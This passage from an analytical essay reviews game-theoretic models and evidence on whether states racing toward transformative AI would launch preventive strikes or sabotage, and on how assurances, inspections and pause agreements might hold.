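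The threat of racing enforces this pact. Stafford and Trager leave conflict and sabotage to future work, but adding a strike to their example shows why the omission matters. At their discount factor of 0.95, a loss of 4 in every period adds up to 80. That loss would start only some time after the pact begins, so at the outset the laggard's expected loss is about 35, roughly the value of the technology it will receive. Now suppose the laggard could destroy the leader's project permanently and was sure to succeed. If neither state did any research afterwards, the laggard would strike only if it would lose less than about 2.4 by striking. If it could go on to build transformative AI alone, it would strike even if it would lose 60 by doing so. This is an extreme case, but it shows that a pact may keep the laggard from racing without keeping it from attacking.

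### Promising restraint under the threat of war

Patell and Guest consider a laggard that threatens war. The leader, the United States, tries to show that it would not use a decisive strategic advantage to threaten other countries' survival.

At the start of their game, chance makes the leader either restrained or aggressive, and only the leader knows which. The leader then chooses how costly a signal of restraint to send. The laggard sees the signal and either starts a preventive war, which ends the game, or holds back. If it holds back, the leader gains its decisive advantage and chooses whether to use it against the laggard.

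Suppose the laggard loses 10 if it is overpowered, and each side loses 3 if there is a war. If the laggard thinks there is a 0.6 probability that the leader is restrained, and that an aggressive leader would certainly use its advantage, its expected loss from holding back is 4. This is more than it would lose in a war, so it attacks. It would do the same at any probability of restraint below 0.7.

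Now suppose an aggressive leader would gain 8 from overpowering the laggard, and a restrained leader nothing. The paper's appendices compare four kinds of signal, which differ in when the leader takes a loss. The last column applies these values to a laggard that would otherwise attack.

| Signal | When the leader pays | Example | Size needed to prevent war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | only if it uses its advantage | a public promise that is costly to break | 8 or more |
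| Sunk cost | at once, whatever it does later | the expense of mobilising troops | no size works |
| Installment cost | later, whatever it does | the upkeep of a foreign base | no size works |
| Reducible cost | at once, with a refund for restraint | assets that a third party holds | 8 or more |

Sunk costs fail to signal restraint because an aggressive leader gains more than a restrained one from avoiding an early war. A restrained leader would give up as much as 3 to avoid it, while an aggressive leader would give up as much as 11, because peace also lets it gain 8 later. The aggressive leader can therefore copy any signal that a restrained leader is willing to send. Installment costs fail for the same reason.

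A penalty for using the advantage can work without revealing the leader's type. If the penalty is 8 or more, both types promise restraint and keep the promise, so the laggard does not need to know which type it faces. If the penalty is only 5, an aggressive leader makes the promise, breaks it and still gains 3.

A refundable deposit has the same effect, but the leader also loses it if the laggard attacks anyway. With a deposit of 8, the leader would lose 11 in a war instead of 3. A leader that doubts whether a deposit will reassure the laggard therefore has a reason not to make one.

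Patell and Guest find one situation in which a promise separates restrained leaders from aggressive ones. An aggressive leader may fear that if it leaves its advantage unused, a rival will catch up and threaten it. If it counts that danger as a loss of 3 or more, and the penalty for breaking the promise is at least 11, it prefers an early war to promising restraint. Only restrained leaders then make the promise, so the result is peace if the leader is restrained and war if it is aggressive. A penalty that restrains both types is therefore better for peace than a promise that only restrained leaders make.

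### Finding a penalty that still hurts

The hardest part is finding a penalty that would still matter to a dominant state. Patell and Guest doubt that reputation is enough. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the United States seemed to benefit. Foreign governments might be unable to punish the United States after such a large shift in power.

One of their more speculative proposals is to keep many American AI chips in a country the United States does not control. American developers could use the chips remotely, but the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. This solves a problem with ordinary deposits, where the leader can wait for its refund and then attack. A dominant United States might still take the chips by force, though it would have to reach them before the host destroyed them.

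Another proposal is to build weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. They would reassure a rival only if they made up a large enough part of the American arsenal and the rival could check that the United States had no unrestricted replacements. Both sides would also have a reason to deceive the weapons' sensors. The United States might fake an attack to unlock the weapons, and a rival might hide a real attack to keep them locked. A limit on where a weapon can operate would be easier to check, because the weapon would need to determine only its own location.

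Patell and Guest concede that such measures are far outside normal security policy. They also propose more modest steps, such as requiring Congress to be consulted before a first strike and writing respect for other states' sovereignty into the documents that define how American AI systems should behave. They expect each of these steps to be too weak alone but think several together might be enough.

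### When the leader's intentions change

A laggard may trust the present leader but not its successors. Patell and Guest add a chance that a restrained leader becomes aggressive before it gains its advantage. With the costs above, a laggard that is certain the leader is restrained today will still attack if it thinks the chance of such a change is above 30%. If it is only 90% sure that the leader is restrained today, the threshold falls to about 22%.

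In the tying-hands equilibrium, the penalty is large enough to stop even an aggressive leader, so a change in the leader's intentions would not break the equilibrium, although the appendix presents it as a way this could happen. A penalty of 8 would fail only if the leader came to value dominance at more than 8 or if the penalty weakened. Changing intentions are a more serious problem for assurances that rest on the leader's character, such as a record of restraint or the appointment of cautious officials.

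### How uncertainty makes assurance easier

The game assumes that the leader will certainly gain a decisive advantage. Patell and Guest argue that a laggard that doubts this needs less reassurance. If it thinks the leader has only a 50% chance of gaining one, it attacks only if it puts the chance of restraint below 40%, instead of 70%. If it puts the chance of a decisive advantage below 30%, it never attacks, even if it is certain that the leader is aggressive.

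The argument is convincing for the early part of a race, but the benefit may not last. As the leader approaches a decisive advantage, the laggard may become surer that the leader will get it, which would raise the confidence the laggard needs back towards 0.7. Modest assurances could therefore keep the peace for years and become inadequate just before the leader gains that advantage. Uncertainty also does not reduce the penalty needed to restrain an aggressive leader that already has its advantage.

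An assurance can also reveal how powerful the leader expects to become. Patell and Guest warn that new rules for secret weapons programmes could suggest that AI-derived weapons are on the way. Suppose a laggard sees a 25% chance that the leader will gain a decisive advantage, and so has no reason to attack. The leader then announces strict controls on such weapons. If the laggard now thinks the advantage is 50% likely, and the leader only 35% likely to be restrained, its expected loss from holding back is 3.25, and it attacks in response to a measure meant to reassure it. Patell and Guest expect the benefits of such rules to outweigh this risk, since the rules are only weak evidence that a decisive advantage is near.

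### Inspection that proves too much

Inspection could make an agreement easier to trust, but it can also help an attacker. Coe and Vaynman (2020) argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can threaten a state's security.

In the example of states A and B, suppose A would win a war with probability 0.8, and an agreement to stop racing would save it 0.1. If B learned enough from the inspections to cut A's chance of winning to 0.6, the whole bargaining range would move against A by 0.2. A would refuse the inspections, even though both states would gain from an agreement they could trust without inspections.

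The danger is more direct when the laggard can strike. In the earlier strike game, suppose the leader has agreed to go slow and a strike lowers each side's payoff by 0.7. The laggard does not attack if a strike would succeed 60% of the time. But if the inspections that verify compliance also reveal where the critical equipment is, and this raises the chance of success to 80%, the laggard attacks even though the leader has kept the agreement.

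Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe apply this argument to AI in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). They place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, where civilian and military uses look alike and the technology is used throughout both sectors. A state could hide military work behind civilian work, so inspectors would need extensive access to rule out cheating, possibly including algorithms, training data and plans for using the systems. That access would expose commercial secrets and military weaknesses.

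Nuclear technology was easier to inspect because it occupied a small, separate sector, so a visit to a nuclear power plant revealed little about a state's conventional forces. Vaynman and Volpe therefore consider proposals for an "IAEA for AI" fundamentally flawed. This is a serious objection to using the nuclear treaty as a model for AI, but it applies more to the inspections than to Stafford and Trager's bargain, which can sometimes hold even when one side cannot monitor the other.

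The strength of the objection depends on what inspectors need to check. Counting chips and auditing large data centres would reveal less than reading a state's algorithms, and might be enough to enforce a limit on large training runs, as long as those runs need many chips in known places. But these inspections would also show a rival which buildings to attack.

Vaynman and Volpe suggest aiming instead to keep military AI distinguishable from civilian AI. The leading states and companies could form a cartel that requires military systems to use separate hardware, isolated networks or technical markers. They point out that policy has created such differences before. In the 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in the same way. By the 1970s they had put the missiles in hardened underground silos, while the space rockets stayed above ground,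 so an observer could tell them apart.

This might help states limit particular weapons, but it would not stop a race to AGI. A civilian system that could do almost any cognitive work might give its owner a decisive advantage even if it carried no military marker. Vaynman and Volpe also assume that the major powers will reach important milestones at nearly the same time and that others will see the breakthroughs. If so, the laggard has little reason to attack. Their proposal fits a close and fairly open race better than the one that worries Patell and Guest.

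In the same volume, Karl Mueller recommends looking first for protective measures that do not alarm a rival, such as a better ability to identify who carried out a covert attack.

### Why an agreement may run out of time

Even an agreement that both sides can verify may stop working after a while. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause in which two countries stop improving their AI but continue safety research. Their computing power keeps growing, so a country that cheats later in the pause can advance faster, and the other has less time to respond.

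In the main example, the laggard is six months behind and computing power doubles every six months. If the laggard cheats on the first day of the pause, it needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level, rather than six, because about 81% of its progress has been coming from ideas that spread from the leader, and this source runs out as the gap closes. If it starts cheating after a year of pausing, it needs only 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7 months, although the visible gap has not changed.

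The countries can pay for monitoring, which may reveal cheating early enough for the other country to restart its own programme. Before monitoring costs, each country gets 2.5 if both comply and 1 if both race. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if the other doesn't find out in time and 1 if it does, so a 32% chance of timely discovery removes the gain from cheating. Detecting a breach sooner costs more, and each country will pay at most 1.5, the amount it gains if both comply instead of racing.

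| Months into the pause | Months a cheating laggard needs to catch up | Monitoring cost for each country | Payoff from complying, after monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

The agreement stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months, when the catch-up time falls to 6.9 months. Both countries could still deter cheating after that, but they would rather race than pay for deterrence. Even with just enough monitoring to deter cheating, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time.

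The date depends heavily on the assumptions. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement can last until month 31.8, close to the end of the proposed 36-month pause. If it costs twice as much, no agreement is possible even at the start. The date moves earlier, to month 10.9, if restarting development is delayed by two months or if computing power doubles every three months. If the agreement also commits the laggard to match the leader's safety research, complying becomes more valuable and the date moves later, to month 25.5.

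These figures make long pauses look difficult. Gan applies the test to Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project under which the United States and China would pause from 2035 to 2040. The example shows that negotiators cannot judge how long an agreement will last from the size of the leader's advantage alone. It does not show that a five-year pause would fail, because the payoffs and the monitoring cost are invented.

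More closely matched rivals have less time. At the start of the pause, a laggard that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader needs only 4.4 months to catch up, and no agreement is possible at the original monitoring cost. Two countries with equal capabilities can still agree if only a long lead would be decisive for a cheat. If a decisive lead requires 12 months of normal progress, the agreement can last until month 12.4, but if it requires only six, the agreement cannot begin. Stafford and Trager's pact is similarly weak when the gap is small, because a laggard that is very close prefers to race.

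The model also includes the resources used for monitoring but not the loss of security that Coe and Vaynman describe. If exposure to inspectors lowers each country's payoff by a further 0.5, the most each will spend on monitoring falls from 1.5 to 1, and the agreement stops being worthwhile after about 6 months instead of 18.9.

These dates matter only if cheating is decisive. In Gan's simulation, a laggard that cheats from the first day overtakes the paused leader, but the leader still reaches the final level of AI first if it restarts on schedule after 36 months. The laggard's lead is temporary, so it is valuable only if the laggard can use it while it lasts, perhaps to attack or coerce the leader.

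The threat to restart must also be credible. When Gan replaces the invented risks with those of the underlying scenario, a race begun at the start of the pause has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. At that risk, a leader that caught the laggard cheating would rather keep waiting than join the race. Safety research gradually makes a race less dangerous, so the threat becomes credible after 6.1 months. The agreement works only from then until month 10.4.

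A strike could replace racing as the punishment for cheating. Suppose a strike leaves a cheater caught in time with a payoff of 0 instead of 1, and the other payoffs stay the same. A 22% chance of timely discovery is then enough to deter cheating, and the agreement can last until about month 30 instead of month 18.9. As in the earlier strike game, threatening a strike may also be more credible than threatening to race when a race would be very dangerous. But Gan assumes that monitoring never produces a false finding. With false alarms, hidden progress could again become a cause of attack, and the country attacked might have complied.

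## Choosing values for the model: how likely is a preventive attack?

The worked cases used invented numbers, so they show when an attack would make sense but not how likely one is. To get closer to a forecast, a modeller needs values for the size and speed of the power shift, the length of the lead, the chance that a strike succeeds, the conflict cost, and leaders' beliefs about all of these. Most of the evidence comes from historical analogies, expert argument and simulation games. It can rule out some values but cannot support a precise probability.

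### Why attack looks unlikely overall

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025), a RAND working paper, is the most direct attempt at an overall judgement. Burdette and Demelash assume that rapid progress toward AGI continues, develop a framework of variables that shape the pressure for preventive war, apply it to AGI, and work through three scenarios. They conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, but that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own AGI monopoly than to prevent a rival's. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusions but refers to preventive attacks instead of preventive war. This matters for a modeller because a limited strike may not lead to a war.

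The model needs a numerical probability of preventive attack, so "low" is not enough, and the estimate depends on what leaders believe. According to Clark's (2025) summary in the AI research newsletter *Import AI 430*, the paper concludes that the race makes war more likely "if people believe in powerful AI".

A state that already has a monopoly on AGI may also have a reason to attack, because it may expect to lose its advantage and so be a declining state too. In the worked case of preventive war, suppose the leader would win a war now with probability 0.95 but expects even odds after one more period, and war lowers each side's payoff by C. If the leader makes the offers, it attacks when C is below about 2.1. A laggard that was certain its rival was about to gain such an advantage would attack at any C below 4, so on these numbers an attack to prevent a monopoly looks more likely than an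 attack to preserve one.

The laggard's doubt can reverse the order. If it sees only a 25% chance of a decisive shift, it attacks only if C is below 1.9. The leader has no such doubt about a technology it already owns, and its new weapons may also lower its own cost of fighting. Bargaining power also matters. If the laggard could dictate terms after catching up, the leader would attack whenever C was below 8.5. Burdette and Demelash's ranking is therefore plausible, but it depends on how sceptical the laggard is and who would have more bargaining power afterwards.

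The closest historical case, the American monopoly on atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, counts somewhat against assuming a high probability of preventive attack. Some Americans argued for attacking the Soviet Union before it could build its own bomb, but the government never attacked. American intelligence expected the first Soviet bomb several years later than it came, and the early American arsenal was small. An AGI monopolist might have better information and more effective weapons, so the case is a reason to be cautious about choosing a high value but doesn't rule one out.

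### How far power would shift

Fearon, whose theory of war underlies many of these models, argues in a chapter of the 2025 volume by Kreps and colleagues that AGI is unlikely to end the mutual vulnerability of nuclear powers. To disarm a well-prepared rival, a state would have to carry out an extremely complex attack that it could never test under real conditions. The rival could use decoys, act unpredictably, disconnect its systems from outside networks or deliver its weapons by other means. Fearon thinks a perfect defence against nuclear attack would face similar obstacles. If nuclear powers remain vulnerable to each other, even a state with an enormous economic and conventional military lead could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

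If he is right, the laggard's position will decline much less than in the worked case. Suppose nuclear weapons protect 60% of what the laggard and leader might dispute, such as their territory and political independence, and AGI shifts power only over the other 40%, such as trade and influence in other countries. The threshold for C then falls from 4 to 1.6. Starting a war would also put the protected 60% at risk, which would raise C and give the laggard even less reason to attack.

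Fearon expects the greater danger to be that AGI could help individuals and small groups make weapons of mass destruction, or help hostile actors undermine trust within a society. A strike on a rival state's data centres would do little to prevent either if the necessary systems had already spread.

Rendall and colleagues are less confident that anyone can set such limits on a superintelligence. They compare people trying to judge whether it could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. They also object to Fearon's doubts about defining something nobody can yet conceive of, because a danger can be hard to conceive of and still be probable. Their argument is a good reason to use a wide range of values for the shift in power, but it does not show that the shift will be large. A government deciding whether to attack would need a positive reason to expect a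 large shift.

### How fast it would shift

Estimates of speed vary just as widely. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts. More than half thought there was at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. The survey measures opinion about technology in general, not military power. Sceptics, including Fearon, note that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production before they are useful.

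In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND argues that superintelligence will emerge more slowly, through many small steps and at different times in different fields. In biology and strategic decision-making, for example, causes interact in ways that even a very intelligent system may be unable to predict. Scientific discoveries also need validation, and factories have to make the goods. He concludes that no single moment is likely to give one country complete dominance.

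In the worked case, the laggard never attacked when its chance of winning fell in nine equal steps, though very patient states could still fight over a slow decline. If change is gradual, as Mazarr argues, it therefore lowers the risk of war more reliably when governments care mainly about the next few years. His case is strongest where progress depends on factories, laboratories or soldiers, and weaker for cyberattacks, since a state can copy and use new software almost immediately.

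A slower race could also be dangerous. Sarah Kreps, writing in the same volume as Fearon, argues that the long period before AGI may be more dangerous than AGI itself, because states will be unsure what their rivals can do. She thinks a faster and more transparent race could shorten that period. Miles Brundage instead sees speed as the problem, because rivals under pressure neglect safety and security. He expects that by 2027 AI will be able to do most economically valuable computer-based tasks.

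These arguments concern different causes of war. Suppose uncertainty creates a 2% risk of a mistaken attack each year. The total risk is about 18% over ten years and 6% over three. But compressing the same change into three years also gives the leader less time to compensate the laggard, which may create a motive for deliberate attack. A faster race is therefore safer only if it reduces the risk of a mistaken attack by more than it increases the risk of a deliberate one. Kreps's argument also depends on the faster race being transparent, which is doubtful if states fear that openness will help a rival catch up or plan a strike.

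### How large the lead is, and how long it lasts

Comparisons of American and Chinese AI often express the lead in months, meaning the time the laggard takes to match a result the leader has already achieved. This measure is useful, but the power gap it implies depends on the pace of progress. If performance on a task doubles every six months, a six-month lead makes the leader's system twice as good. If AI research accelerates until performance doubles every month, the same lead makes it 64 times as good.

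Tests of released models also leave out much of what the strike game requires. They do not cover systems that a developer keeps internal, the number of copies each country can run, or how well its armed forces use them. Comparing open models, whose parameters anyone can download, with closed ones shows how quickly a capability becomes public, but not how far China's best unreleased system is behind the best American one. A small gap on cyber tasks is some evidence about cyberattacks, but little about missile defence or weapons production.

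The countries may also value different kinds of lead. According to Mazarr, most reports on official Chinese thinking agree that Chinese experts do not expect a moment of profound strategic disadvantage. These experts regard the wide use of AI as at least as important as having the best model, and expect open models to bring long-term influence even if they are less powerful. An American lead of a few months in model performance may therefore alarm Beijing less than it does in formal models of the race.

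The length of the lead matters at least as much as its present size. In the worked case, a lead of one period gave the laggard no reason to attack. If a period is a year, a stable six-month gap gives little reason for preventive war. The laggard has more reason to attack if the leader might use those six months to automate its AI research and pull away permanently. Testing existing models can't settle whether that would happen, because it depends on how automation affects progress.

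### Whether a strike would work

Mazarr thinks the threat of sabotage is not credible because, without nuclear weapons, neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland. Rendall and colleagues add that it is unclear whether cyberattacks would be enough.

However, a strike might succeed without destroying everything if it delayed the leader long enough. Suppose the leader needs 12 more months of work and the laggard needs 18. A strike disables 60% of the leader's computing capacity for a year, and the leader's progress falls in proportion. The leader now needs 19.2 months, so the laggard finishes first. If the strike disables only 30%, the leader needs 15.6 months and still wins.

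If the leader is more than 12 months ahead, even a strike that stopped all its work for a year would not put the laggard ahead. A larger lead gives the laggard a stronger motive to attack but makes the same amount of damage less useful. This calculation ignores retaliation against the laggard's data centres, which would reduce the benefit further. A delay might still be worthwhile if it gave the two countries time to negotiate.

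Mazarr also objects that there is no obvious point at which to attack. He doubts that intelligence on a rival's AI progress would be reliable enough to justify starting a war. In an earlier essay, he and two colleagues warned that each side would watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia". Gradual progress makes the decision harder. If the laggard's expected payoff falls from 4 to 0 in 20 equal steps, waiting through the next step lowers its payoff by only 0.2, while a strike lowers it by 2. A government that looks only one step ahead will keep postponing an attack, though it might attack if it considered all 20 steps.

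*Superintelligence Strategy*, which argues that sabotage should be expected, covers a wide range of attacks, from covert interference with training runs to physical damage. This range partly answers both objections. A saboteur might need access to only one important training run, and a state that can respond in small ways doesn't need to identify a single moment that would justify war. It could begin repeated interference while the danger was still uncertain.

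The reply is much more convincing for minor sabotage than for stopping a determined leader. Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010 and widely attributed to the United States and Israel, is thought to have destroyed about a thousand Iranian centrifuges. It did not start a war, but Iran replaced the machines and continued enriching uranium. A model should therefore give covert sabotage a low cost and perhaps a good chance of causing some delay, but a low chance of ending the project.

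### What a strike would cost

Because the United States and China both have nuclear weapons, there is a limit to the risk that either should accept in an open attack. Suppose the laggard would lose 0.5 from a strike without nuclear escalation and a further 100, ten times the value of holding the whole stake forever, if nuclear war followed. If it attacks only when its expected loss is below 4, as in the worked case, it must put the chance of nuclear war below 3.5%. If it puts the loss from nuclear war at 20 instead, it will accept a chance of up to 17.5%. No one can estimate the chance of escalation accurately enough to choose confidently between these cases.

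Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. They make an exception for a government whose rival might gain a decisive strategic advantage, and compare this to the United States' willingness to risk nuclear war in the 1962 Cuban missile crisis. They think an attack would be especially likely if the rival's leading AI systems were evidently undergoing an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI faster and faster.

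The Cuban comparison supports only part of this claim. President Kennedy accepted a serious risk of war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, but he chose a naval blockade over an air strike and then negotiated. The missiles were visible in photographs, and everyone understood what they could do. An intelligence explosion inside a data centre might not be visible or easy to understand until it was too late to attack.

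Secrecy could make sabotage less risky for the attacker, because the victim cannot credibly threaten retaliation if it doesn't know whom to punish. In his chapter of the Kreps volume, Karl Mueller notes that a large strike would be obvious, but a cyberattack, an assassination or an act of sabotage might remain covert.

RAND's *Infinite Potential* report on its Societal Warfare games offers some evidence of this problem. RAND ran seven two-hour games between June 2025 and April 2026, with former federal officials among the players. In the scenario, China exploited American fears about AI and jobs, then physically attacked AI infrastructure. Players struggled to establish who was responsible and agree on a response in time. The designers wrote the attack into the scenario, so the games cannot show how likely it is. They suggest only that an attacker might expect a slow response, especially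 if it combined sabotage with genuine domestic protest. A state that expected this would use a lower K in the strike game, though it would suffer heavily if investigators identified it later.

A war could also start over the supply of chips. A large share of the world's advanced chips comes from Taiwan, whose disputed status already creates a risk of conflict between the United States and China. Rendall and colleagues argue that an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to lead to war. A model in which states can attack only data centres omits this risk. It also omits motives unrelated to AI, such as China's long-standing claim to the island, which could make China more willing to fight at a given conflict cost.

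### The record of attacks on nuclear programmes

States have attacked nuclear programmes several times. Iran bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1980 and Israel destroyed it in 1981. Israel destroyed a reactor in Syria in 2007, and in June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed nuclear sites in Iran. These attacks show that some governments will use force to stop a rival from gaining a powerful technology, even before the rival has built a weapon.

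These cases are less encouraging about what a strike can achieve. After losing the Osirak reactor, Iraq put more effort into a secret weapons programme. An early American intelligence assessment of the June 2025 strikes estimated that they had set Iran back by a few months, while the Pentagon later estimated up to two years. In the earlier example, where the laggard was six months behind, a delay of three months would not change the order of finish, but a delay of two years would.

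None of these targets had nuclear weapons, so the attacker didn't have to fear nuclear retaliation. The Osirak and Syrian attacks each targeted a single reactor, whereas an attack on American or Chinese AI might have to disable hundreds of sites. Israel also had much stronger air power than the countries it attacked. Applying the rate of attack on nuclear programmes directly to the AI race would therefore mean assuming a lower cost of war and a higher chance of success than either great power could expect.

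Existing nuclear powers are safer from preventive attack partly because the power shift that nuclear weapons brought is already over. The AI race would involve a second shift, between countries that both have nuclear weapons, so their current safety doesn't show that they will never attack each other over AI.

Two Cold War cases are closer to that situation. In 1969, five years after China's first nuclear test, a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how the United States would react to an attack on Chinese nuclear facilities. The Soviet Union did not attack, although China's arsenal was still small. It also did not attack the United States in the 1980s over the Strategic Defense Initiative, but many experts doubted that the planned missile defence would work, and the Soviet Union had years to develop countermeasures.

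These cases support a low estimate for an open attack, especially when the shift is slow or uncertain, but they don't justify an estimate of zero. In May 2025, India and Pakistan, both nuclear-armed, struck targets on each other's territory with missiles and drones before agreeing to a ceasefire. That conflict was not about a technological lead, but it shows that nuclear weapons do not rule out limited strikes.

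### What leaders believe

A government acts on the power shift it expects, and that expectation may be wrong. Mueller gives the example of a state that attacks because it fears AGI will make a disarming strike possible, when AGI could never do so.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) gives some evidence of how beliefs affect policy. It reports on a series of exercises about the arrival of AGI with people in government roles. Participants' recommendations to the US government depended on how much time they thought it had to respond, which in turn depended on how they defined AGI. Those who thought the first country to get AGI would gain an advantage favoured a more aggressive response, though not necessarily an attack, even though it would have to bypass normal government procedures. The exercises do not prove that the belief caused the preference, because people already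 inclined towards forceful policies may have been readier to believe in a first-mover advantage.

RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) introduces Breakwater, a game about when competitors might use cyberattacks, military force or other measures outside normal peacetime policy to slow a rival's AI progress. The game is also meant to show how beliefs about the path and timing of AI development affect strategy and willingness to take risks, and what makes the competition more or less stable. RAND describes its findings from early plays as initial observations and hypotheses. They can suggest which variables a model should include, but the share of games that end in an attack would not be a good estimate of the real probability, because players do not face the destruction of their own cities and a game designed to study preventive attacks makes that option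 prominent.

Breakwater could still provide better evidence about beliefs if RAND ran many games with the same military facts but gave different groups different forecasts of AI progress. If the group that expected a sudden breakthrough attacked more often, that would be more informative than a difference between people who chose their own beliefs.

Governments' actions suggest limited belief in a decisive race. Rendall and colleagues report that policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have concrete evidence of it. The researchers see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and find no clear sign that China is trying to reach superintelligence before the United States. The American government has repeatedly loosened its controls on advanced chips, for example by allowing Nvidia to ship H200 chips to China under certain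 conditions. It probably would not have done this if it were sure that the first state to reach superintelligence would dominate the world. President Trump has nevertheless said that whoever wins at AI wins, which suggests a stronger belief in a decisive race than American chip policy does.

Such beliefs can change quickly. In RAND's 2026 podcast *AGI Rideout*, Frelinger warns that expectations about AGI allow misunderstanding and fears that countries create for themselves. Mueller thinks it is dangerous to believe that one state will inevitably dominate after crossing some threshold.

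Clark concludes that advisers who explain to government leaders how powerful AI might become could help them prepare, but could also make them more willing to attack. Keeping leaders uninformed is still a poor way to prevent war, because they may learn about the danger later from a rival's breakthrough, when they have less time to negotiate. Informing them early also gives them a chance to learn why a strike might fail.

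A modeller also has to allow for the possibility that these beliefs change together. Suppose an attack requires a government to expect a decisive shift, to learn of it in time and to accept the risk of nuclear war, and each condition has a 25% chance of being met. If the three are independent, the chance of attack is about 1.6%. Now suppose there is a 20% chance of an unmistakable intelligence explosion, in which case each condition has a 70% chance of being met, and that otherwise each has a chance of about 14%. Each condition still has an average chance of 25%, but the chance of attack rises to about 7%. These figures are invented, but they show that the overall risk can be low even when the risk in one particular situation is much higher.

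The table combines the evidence with the results of the earlier worked cases. C and K are the conflict costs in the preventive-war and strike games.

| Input | Range of evidence | Effect on the equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the power shift | Fearon expects nuclear vulnerability to survive AGI; Rendall and colleagues doubt that anyone can predict what superintelligence could do | with even odds now, a fall to 0.45 never leads to attack; a fall to 0.05 does if C is below 4 |
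| Speed of the shift | Mazarr expects many steps, often over years; over half of surveyed experts saw at least even odds of a more than tenfold acceleration within five years | a sudden shift favours attack; a slow one favours peace unless states are very patient |
| Length of the lead | tests of released models measure present gaps; espionage might end a lead, while automated research might make it permanent | a one-period lead gives the laggard no reason to attack; a ten-period lead does if C is below 3.5; a leader about to lose its advantage may attack |
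| Chance that a strike succeeds | low for destroying hundreds of sites; possibly higher for a short covert delay | at a K of 1, above 60% the threat slows the leader; from 20% to 60% a strike occurs; below 20% the leader races unharmed |
| Conflict cost | from sabotage without retaliation to nuclear war | at an 80% chance of success, K below 0.8 leads to a strike; from 0.8 to 4 the threat slows the leader; above 4 the threat is not credible |
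| Leaders' beliefs | from dismissing superintelligence as science fiction to expecting the winner to dominate | below about a 12% chance of a decisive shift, no attack; at 50%, attack if C is below 3.2 |
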